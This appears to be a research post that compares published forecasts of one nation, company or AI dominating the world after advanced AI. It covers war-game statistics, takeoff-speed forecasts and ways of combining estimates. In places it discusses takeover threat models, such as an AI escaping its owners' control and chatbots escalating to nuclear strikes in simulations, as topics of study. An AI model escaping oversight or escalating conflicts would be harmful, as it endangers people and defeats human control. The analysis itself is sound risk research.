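Researchers have also had chatbots play the leaders of countries in international crises. These games have measured how often nuclear war occurs, but not how often one side comes to dominate through AI. In the tests described in Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026), the chatbots often escalated, and the games usually involved nuclear strikes. Semafor warned against applying the results to the real world because the scenarios were extreme, with governments often facing a first strike or annihilation.

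An essay in War on the Rocks cites research by Kenneth Payne in which at least one player used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. In the essay's own games, the AI models chose ways out of the crisis until the game's objectives changed. The essay suggests that the objectives explain the escalation better than the models' own tendencies do, but it covers only three cases with a few runs each.

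Software can play the same game thousands of times, which makes chance variation very small. If 950 of 1,000 games ended in nuclear use, the 95% interval would run from about 93.5% to 96.2%. But if a different objective made the models back down, the true rate under that objective could be far outside that range.

### What an ending rate could mean

As a hypothetical example, if 5 of the 43 Intelligence Rising games ended with one dominant actor, the rate would be 12%. The 95% interval would be about 5% to 24%, using the Wilson method, a standard formula for small samples. That interval would estimate how often the game ends in dominance when similar people play it under the same rules, not how likely dominance is in reality.

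Nobody can calculate even the rate for the game from the published study, because the facilitators filled in a documentation form for only 17 of the 43 games. They also wrote client reports after about a quarter of the games, some of which may be among those 17, so at least 15 or so games have neither a form nor a report.

If two of the 17 forms described a dominant actor, and nothing were known about the other 26 games, then anywhere from 2 to 28 of the 43 games (5% to 65%) could have had one. The facilitators remember games without forms, so the uncertainty is smaller than that range suggests. But people may remember a dramatic takeover better than an ordinary tie, and facilitators may be more likely to write up an interesting game.

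The games aren't fully independent either, because the same three people ran them and regularly compared notes. They also differed in how they decided questions such as whether an advanced AI was safe. Suppose each facilitator ran about 14 games, and the results of games with the same facilitator had a correlation of 0.1. The 43 games would then carry about as much information as 18 independent ones:

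43 / (1 + 13.3 × 0.1) ≈ 18.

With 2 dominant endings in 17 games, for comparison, the 95% interval would be about 3% to 34%.

The players came from a fairly narrow group. Of the 43 games, 21 were in the United Kingdom and seven in the United States. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. In at least 25 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Their knowledge probably made the moves more realistic, but it also means that many of them already had similar ideas about how an AI race would go.

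Players acting as China's leaders usually behaved more consistently than those acting as American leaders, and took AI safety at least as seriously. Most of these players were from Europe or the United States, and many felt less comfortable playing Chinese roles. The results may therefore show how Westerners who worry about AI imagine a sensible Chinese government.

Experience with the game can also affect how it ends, whereas a real government can't learn the rules of an AI race by playing it several times. In a session described online, an experienced player representing China put large resources into secret moves from the first turn. China built a powerful cyber advantage even though its first two rolls failed.

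The finding that no team ever delayed deployment is harder to attribute to the players' backgrounds. Many of them knew about the dangers, and the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost all the games. Zero delays out of 43 gives a 95% interval of 0% to about 8% for the rate of delay. Still, nobody dies if the AI in a game turns out to be unsafe, and after four or five hours players may want to see what happens. Real executives would have much more to lose than players, whether they deployed or waited.

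Games are better suited to showing how a rule or a policy changes the result. Organisers could play one version of Intelligence Rising with two-year turns and another with one-month turns, keeping everything else the same. If the shorter turns raised the share of dominant endings from 20% to 50%, the organisers would need about 39 games of each version, or 78 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is nearly twice as many games as the facilitators studied over four years.

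## Putting the estimates on a common scale

The published probabilities for events that resemble dominance range from well under 1% to 75%. Forecasts of who will be first, or ahead, go higher. The table below omits scenarios and strategy games because nobody has published a probability or a count for their endings. A dash means the number of people is unknown.

| Source | Date | Event | Taken as given | Horizon | Method | People | Value |
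|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthis | November 2024 | One superintelligence becomes more powerful than any single government | Nothing stated | None | Personal list | 1 | 75% |
| Tomasik | 2015 or earlier, since kept | A singleton of any sort | Nothing stated | "Eventually" | Personal list | 1 | 72% |
| Manifold | December 2025 | Anthis's event | Nothing stated | Closes in 2300 | Play-money market | 18 | 64% |
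| Stafforini | November 2020 | Tomasik's event | Nothing stated | "Eventually" | Personal list | 1 | 60% |
| Kilian and colleagues | 2022 | One laboratory or government programme keeps advanced AI to itself | Radically transformative AI is possible this century | Roughly 2030–2070 | Survey rating, not a probability | 79 | 38% |
| Metaculus | November 2025 | One AI system produces over half of world output | Transformative AI | 5 years | Scored forecasts | 59 | 33% |
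| Kokotajlo | September 2019 | One project or AI could take over if it chose to | An Industrial Revolution 10 to 100 times faster | None | Essay, argument later withdrawn | 1 | 30% or more |
| *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* | After April 2025 | One nation gains and uses a decisive advantage, without catastrophe | Superintelligence | None | Calculation in an essay | 1 | 17% |
| Saeri and colleagues | Late 2025 | Power centralisation does catastrophic harm | Reasonable efforts to reduce risks | 5 years | Delphi survey | 272 | Above 10% |
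| will_aldred, on Metaculus | November 2025 | An AI company is a military power | AGI without extinction | 5 years | Scored forecasts | 59 | 6% |
| Metaculus | June 2026 | One AI company dominates the world economy | AGI without extinction | 5 years | Scored forecasts | 58 in July 2025 | 5% |
| Hanson | 2023 | One AI escapes its owners' control and takes over | Nothing stated | None | Essay | 1 | "Much less than one percent" |
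| Metaculus | June 2026 | Alphabet, Anthropic or OpenAI builds AGI first | AGI | Closes in 2075 | Scored forecasts | 78 | 81% |
| Anderson-Samways and Delaney | 2025 | The US government leads the first project to speed up AI research tenfold | An American system by 2035 | End of 2035 | Workshop | 11 | 34% |
| Justin Lin | January 2026 | A Chinese company overtakes the American leaders | Nothing stated | 3–5 years | Remark at a meeting | 1 | Below 20% |
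| Polymarket | 24 November 2026 | Google tops a chatbot leaderboard | Nothing | 6 days | Market price | – | 97% |

Only two pairs of rows are about the same event. Stafforini answered Tomasik's question, and Manifold's traders bet on Anthis's.

### Changing the condition or the deadline

Arithmetic can roughly remove some of the differences. On the site Reducing Suffering, Tomasik gives an 80% chance that humans will eventually build human-level AGI if nothing else disrupts civilisation. Suppose 80% is also his overall chance of AGI. If his 72% chance of a singleton comes entirely from futures with AGI, his chance of a singleton given AGI is 90% (72/80). If every future without AGI also has a singleton, it is 65% ((72 − 20)/80). The same calculation gives a range of 53% to 71% for Stafforini, who puts the chance of AGI at 85%.

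Adding a deadline requires a forecast of timing. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* gives about a 50% chance that the world settles into one of the three outcomes by the end of 2031. If domination by one nation is as likely to come early as the other two outcomes, the chance of it happening by then is half of 17%, or about 8%. It may come earlier than the others, since a project that races to dominate presumably builds superintelligence sooner.

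Converting an estimate for one event into an estimate for another is harder. To get from the probability that an AI produces half of world output to the probability that a company dominates, a forecaster has to estimate how much of the gain the company keeps, and few people have published anything on that.

Converting estimates to a common scale cannot correct for the way each question was asked. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) describes an extreme case from a 2023 survey about human extinction by 2100. When respondents answered in percent, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw example odds for events such as a lightning strike, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Several estimates in the table come from a single question format that nobody has tested against another.

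### A chain from takeoff to dominance

One way to organise the different events is to treat them as steps towards dominance. If somebody builds AGI, then

P(dominance) = Σ P(speed) × P(actor is first, given speed) × P(lead is large enough) × P(lead is used and kept).

The sum runs over every takeoff speed and every actor, and the last two probabilities are each conditional on everything to their left. An actor can be a company, a state or an AI pursuing its own goals. The formula leaves out a singleton founded by treaty and a runner-up that overtakes the leader, so anyone who thinks either is likely would have to add it separately.

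| Link | Sources that inform it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff speed | Forecasts of the time from AGI to superintelligence | An agreed start and finish |
| Who is first | Metaculus, Manifold, the workshop on US government projects | Separate forecasts for fast and slow takeoffs |
| Lead is large enough | Leaderboards and test scores for today's leads, scenarios and essays for how leads might grow | The size of lead that would be enough |
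| Lead is used and kept | Policy essays, strategy games, the guesses in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* | Any measurement |

The third link has been only partly measured. On one index, Chinese models were about four months behind American ones in mid-2026, but nobody knows whether a four-month lead would be enough. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* implies that once AI has automated the main bottlenecks in AI research, almost any lead would be enough unless countries agree to stop.

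Nobody has measured the fourth link, because nobody has ever had such a lead in AI. The nearest precedent is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, which ended without the United States using it to take over the world. The writers disagree about whether the holder of a decisive lead in AI would show the same restraint. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* finds it implausible that several groups could hold a decisive advantage one after another without using it to secure their influence over the future. In 2019, Kokotajlo did not expect a human group to use such an advantage.

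Keeping a lead may also conflict with using it safely. In the AXRP interview, Lifland said that he and his colleagues tried to write a version of *AI 2027* that would end well even if a slowdown of two or three months wasn't enough to make AI safe, but they couldn't find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic. A leader that has to stop for longer than its lead must either give up the lead or risk its own AI ending up in charge.

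The second link affects the total less than the number of forecasts about it suggests. If every actor were equally able to exploit being first, their chances of being first would add up to 100% and drop out of the formula. Anthropic's rise on Metaculus from 18% to 26% would then change who might dominate but not the chance that somebody does.

Who is first affects the overall chance of domination if some actors are better placed to dominate than others. Suppose a government that is first goes on to dominate 80% of the time, and a company 50% of the time. If there is an 11% chance that a government project is first, the overall chance of domination is 53% (0.11 × 0.8 + 0.89 × 0.5). If there is a 34% chance, about three times as high, the overall chance is 60%, only seven points more.

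### How takeoff speed changes the total

Suppose, again for illustration, that under a fast takeoff the lead is large enough 80% of the time and the leader uses and keeps it in 75% of those cases. Dominance then has a 60% chance. Under a slow takeoff the two figures might be 25% and 40%, for a 10% chance. The total depends on how likely a fast takeoff is:

- With a 30% chance of a fast takeoff, the total is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10% = 25%.
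- With a 70% chance, it is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%.

Each 10-percentage-point increase in the chance of a fast takeoff raises the chance of dominance by 5 points. Two people who agree on how much a lead helps could therefore differ by 20 points on the chance of dominance because they disagree about how likely a fast takeoff is.

But disagreement about takeoff speed can't explain the lowest and highest estimates. With these values the total always lies between 10% and 60%, while the estimate for a dominant company is 5% and Anthis's is 75%. Anthis gives a fairly slow takeoff a 70% chance. Even if a fast takeoff made a single dominant superintelligence certain, Anthis would need to give it a 64% chance under a slow takeoff to reach 75% overall ((75 − 30)/70). Someone who gives a fast takeoff the same 30% chance but a dominant company only 5% overall can give that company at most a 7% chance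 under a slow takeoff (5/70).

These two people either disagree about what a given speed of AI progress would lead to, or mean different things by dominance. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* likewise treats the speed of progress and the number of leading actors as separate variables.

### Forecasts of the time from AGI to superintelligence

The Metaculus question *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) collects forecasts of the time between weak AGI and superintelligence. "Weak" AGI is a lower bar than the one in the site's main AGI question. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, starts from an AI that could do 90% of knowledge work and gives separate forecasts for two endpoints.

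| Forecast | Date | Finish line | 25% chance it takes less than | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 283 forecasters | November 2024 | Superintelligence | 12.1 months | 42.2 months | 141.6 months |
| Metaculus, 320 forecasters | July 2025 | Superintelligence | 8.2 months | 29.9 months | 120 months |
| Metaculus, 332 forecasters | October 2025 | Superintelligence | – | 32.6 months | – |
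| Metaculus, 357 forecasters | October 2026 | Superintelligence | 8.5 months | 28.1 months | 117 months |
| Alexander | June 2026 | AI obviously smarter than the top geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| Alexander | June 2026 | AI that could advance technology by a century in one year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |

The Metaculus median fell by a third in two years, but the range is still very wide. In July 2025 the combined forecast gave a 12% chance to a gap of more than 50 years and a 1% chance to a gap of less than a day. A two-month lead could be decisive if the gap is less than a day but would be worthless if it is more than 50 years.

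The choice of endpoint also makes a large difference. Alexander's median is four years for one endpoint and ten for the other, and both forecasts assume no nuclear war and no international pause. On a related Metaculus question about the first superintelligent "oracle", an AI that answers questions, 240 forecasters had a median of 22.4 months in October 2025, ten months shorter than the median for superintelligence in general.

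The start of the 28 months is also uncertain. In October 2026 the Metaculus median for weak AGI was September 2027. Adding 28 months gives January 2030, ten months before the site's median date for the first general AI. The medians of separate questions needn't be consistent, and far more people had answered the questions about dates than the one about the gap. Still, the 28 months shouldn't be read as the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, because much of that time may pass before AI reaches human level in everything.

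Lifland's forecast begins when AI can do all of a leading project's coding. The AI Futures Project published it in December 2025, giving both its model's output under his settings and his own view. His own probability of a fast takeoff is higher than the model's, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy. Kokotajlo, who works on the same model, trusts it less for takeoff speeds than for dates.

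The next table applies the illustrative calculation to these forecasts, assuming a 60% chance of dominance in a fast takeoff and a 10% chance in a slow one. It gives results for two definitions of a fast takeoff, one lasting less than one year and one lasting less than three. The approximate figures come from drawing a straight line between the published quartiles on a logarithmic time scale.

| Forecast | Under 1 year | Chance of dominance | Under 3 years | Chance of dominance |
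|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland's model | 26% | 23% | 43% | 32% |
| Lifland's own view | 30% | 25% | 60% | 40% |
| Alexander, top-genius finish line | 25% | 23% | About 45% | 32% |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | About 32% | 26% | About 54% | 37% |

The estimated chance of a fast takeoff depends more on whether the cutoff for "fast" is one year or three than on which forecaster is used. Even with the three-year cutoff, none of the forecasts comes near 70%. The Metaculus forecast reaches 70% only if takeoffs of up to about seven years count as fast.

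A leader has less of an advantage in a takeoff of two and a half years than in one of six months, so the 60% should change when the cutoff between fast and slow takeoffs moves. Dividing takeoffs into three speeds works better than two. If the chance of dominance is 30% in takeoffs lasting one to three years, Lifland's own view gives 0.3 × 60% + 0.3 × 30% + 0.4 × 10% = 31%.

### Four readings of one set of beliefs

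*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* shows how much an estimate can depend on definitions, even when the beliefs behind it stay the same. It gives a two-thirds chance of an attempt at dominance and a one-in-four chance that such an attempt avoids catastrophe. Overall, it puts the chance of a multipolar outcome at 25% and of catastrophe at 58%.

| What counts as dominance | Calculation | Result |
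|---|---|---|
| The leading project attempts it | 2/3 | 67% |
| A nation achieves it and humanity avoids catastrophe | 2/3 × 1/4 | 17% |
| A nation achieves it, given that there is no catastrophe | (1/6) / (1/6 + 1/4) | 40% |
| A nation or a single AI ends up in charge | 1/6 + 7/12, at most | 75% |

The last figure is an upper limit, because it assumes that every catastrophe leaves one AI in charge. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* says in a footnote that superintelligent AI could reach either a unipolar or a multipolar outcome after humanity has lost power, and that both count as catastrophe. The figure would be 46% if one AI took over in half of the catastrophes, and 28% if one did so in a fifth of them.

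The *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* by Clarke and colleagues asked for almost exactly the missing number, the share of AI catastrophes in which a single AI takes over. But its answers may not apply to the essay, because the essay's author may have a different mix of catastrophes in mind.

The fourth reading is the closest match for Anthis's event, which also includes an AI that nobody controls. Both figures are 75%, but *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* reaches that number only on an extreme assumption. The 40% is a better match for the Metaculus forecast of a dominant company, because both assume that humanity survives. They still differ on who dominates and by when, and the 40% also excludes an AI takeover that leaves people alive.

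This author's 17% and Anthis's 75% can't show on their own whether the two deeply disagree. Readers would assume they do if a newspaper reported both figures as the chance of dominance.

### How to combine several forecasts

Common ways to combine several people's estimates of the same event include the mean, or average, and the median, or middle answer. Metaculus uses the median. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* takes the median of the forecasters' own median predictions.

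The third method averages the logarithms of people's odds and converts the result back into a probability. A probability *p* has odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so 20% has odds of 0.25, or 1 to 4. On the log-odds scale, going from 1% to 2% is about as big a change as going from 33% to 50%, because both roughly double the odds.

| Three forecasts | Mean | Median | Average of log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10%, 50% | 20% | 10% | 9% |
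| 0.01%, 10%, 50% | 20% | 10% | 2% |

When the lowest forecast falls from 1% to 0.01%, the mean hardly changes, but the log-odds result drops by more than three quarters. A single forecast of exactly zero would make the log-odds result zero. This makes averaging log odds risky for questions about dominance, where one person may write 0.01% to mean "very unlikely" and another may have calculated it. In the extinction survey, averaging the log odds of the two medians, 5% and 1 in 15 million, would give about 1 in 17,000, while their mean would be 2.5%.

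The mean has a different weakness, because a few very high estimates can pull it far from what most forecasters think. On the Metaculus question about a dominant company, the mean was once 14% when the median was 7%. Those figures would result if, for example, 27 people had answered 7% and five had answered about 52%. Averaging the log odds of those answers would have given 10%.

The best way to combine forecasts depends on why they differ. If one of three people is right and nobody knows which, the mean is the natural choice, since it gives each view a one-third chance. The median limits the effect of a few careless answers in a group. Averaging log odds makes more sense when people have different evidence and have thought carefully about small probabilities.

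People who combine forecasts sometimes also push the result further from 50%, because if several people each reach 20% from different evidence, someone who had all of it would probably be more confident. Multiplying the log odds by 1.5, for example, would turn 20% into 11%. If they had all relied on the same evidence, there would be no reason to make this adjustment.

All of these methods assume that the forecasts are of the same event. Suppose two people both see a 40% chance that a single AI will end up in charge and a 10% chance that a single company will. If one publishes only the first figure and the other only the second, the average is 25%, which is neither person's estimate of either outcome. Averaging the 75%, 33%, 17% and 5% in the first table to get 32.5% would have the same problem.

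### Why shared sources matter

The two pairs of estimates that are about the same event can be combined. Tomasik's 72% and Stafforini's 60% come to 66% by any of the three methods, and Anthis's 75% and Manifold's 64% come to about 70%. It is harder to decide how much the second estimate in each pair adds to the first.

If *n* estimates have errors with an average correlation of *r*, they carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. The estimates from Tomasik, Stafforini, Anthis and the Manifold market use questions or ideas borrowed from one another. If the average correlation between their errors were 0.6, the four would be equivalent to about 1.4 independent estimates.

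A larger crowd helps less when its members' forecasts are correlated. With a correlation of 0.3, the 59 people on the Metaculus singleton question would be worth about three independent forecasters, and a million people would still be worth fewer than four. Forecasts can be correlated because people copy one another, read the same arguments, or see the current median before answering.

Some repeated estimates are harder to spot. Pfau cited the Metaculus singleton forecast, then at 45%, as consistent with another writer's claim that nobody could yet rule out a multipolar world. A later forum essay cited forecasters as saying that a multipolar outcome was "about 50% likely", which was probably the same forecast at another date. Someone collecting estimates from both discussions might count one Metaculus question twice.

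Takeoff forecasts also draw on one another. Alexander says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project on timing and prefers Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's earlier ones. His and Lifland's similar estimates of the chance of a takeoff in under a year are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. Deference can be sensible. Tomasik, for example, says his confidence in one interpretation of quantum mechanics rests mainly on its acceptance by nearly everyone he knows of who has written about it. But when many people form beliefs this way, the number who agree mostly reflects how influential the first few writers were.

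### Separating definitions from disagreement

Some of the widest gaps between the estimates can exist without any disagreement. The 5% chance of a dominant company is compatible with Alphabet's 33.1% chance of building AGI first and, for most people, with the 33% on the singleton question.

Tomasik's latest estimate is 12 points higher than Stafforini's, but Tomasik also gives a higher chance of a world government before AGI, 25% compared with 10%. If every such government would last and count as a singleton, subtracting these chances leaves 47% for Tomasik and 50% for Stafforini, so they would nearly agree about singletons that form in any other way.

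In 2015 their singleton estimates nearly matched, at 72% and 70%, according to Stafforini's first list. But they put the chance of a world government before AGI at 35% and 15%, and subtracting those figures leaves 37% and 55%, a difference of 18 points. By 2020 their singleton estimates were visibly different, but the same subtraction gave similar results.

Real disagreement is easiest to see when everyone is answering the same question. On the Metaculus singleton question, the middle half of forecasts in early 2025 spanned 57 percentage points, a spread that is hard to explain by people misreading the rule. The community prediction fell from 50% to 33% by November, though the question hadn't changed.

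Hanson and Anthis probably disagree as well, although they estimate different events. Anthis gives a 75% chance that one superintelligence will become more powerful than any government. If Hanson accepted that figure, he could keep his own scenario below 1% only by thinking that such an AI escapes its owners and takes over in fewer than 1 in 75 of those cases. He would almost certainly reject the 75% instead, because he thinks large, secret leads are so rare.

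Much of the remaining difference between the estimates concerns slow takeoffs. Most of the published forecasts put the chance of a takeoff in under a year at only about 25% to 32%. Anyone who accepts those forecasts and still gives dominance a 75% chance must therefore expect one actor to pull ahead and stay ahead in most of the slower takeoffs too. Kokotajlo's critics in 2019 doubted that a company could do this.
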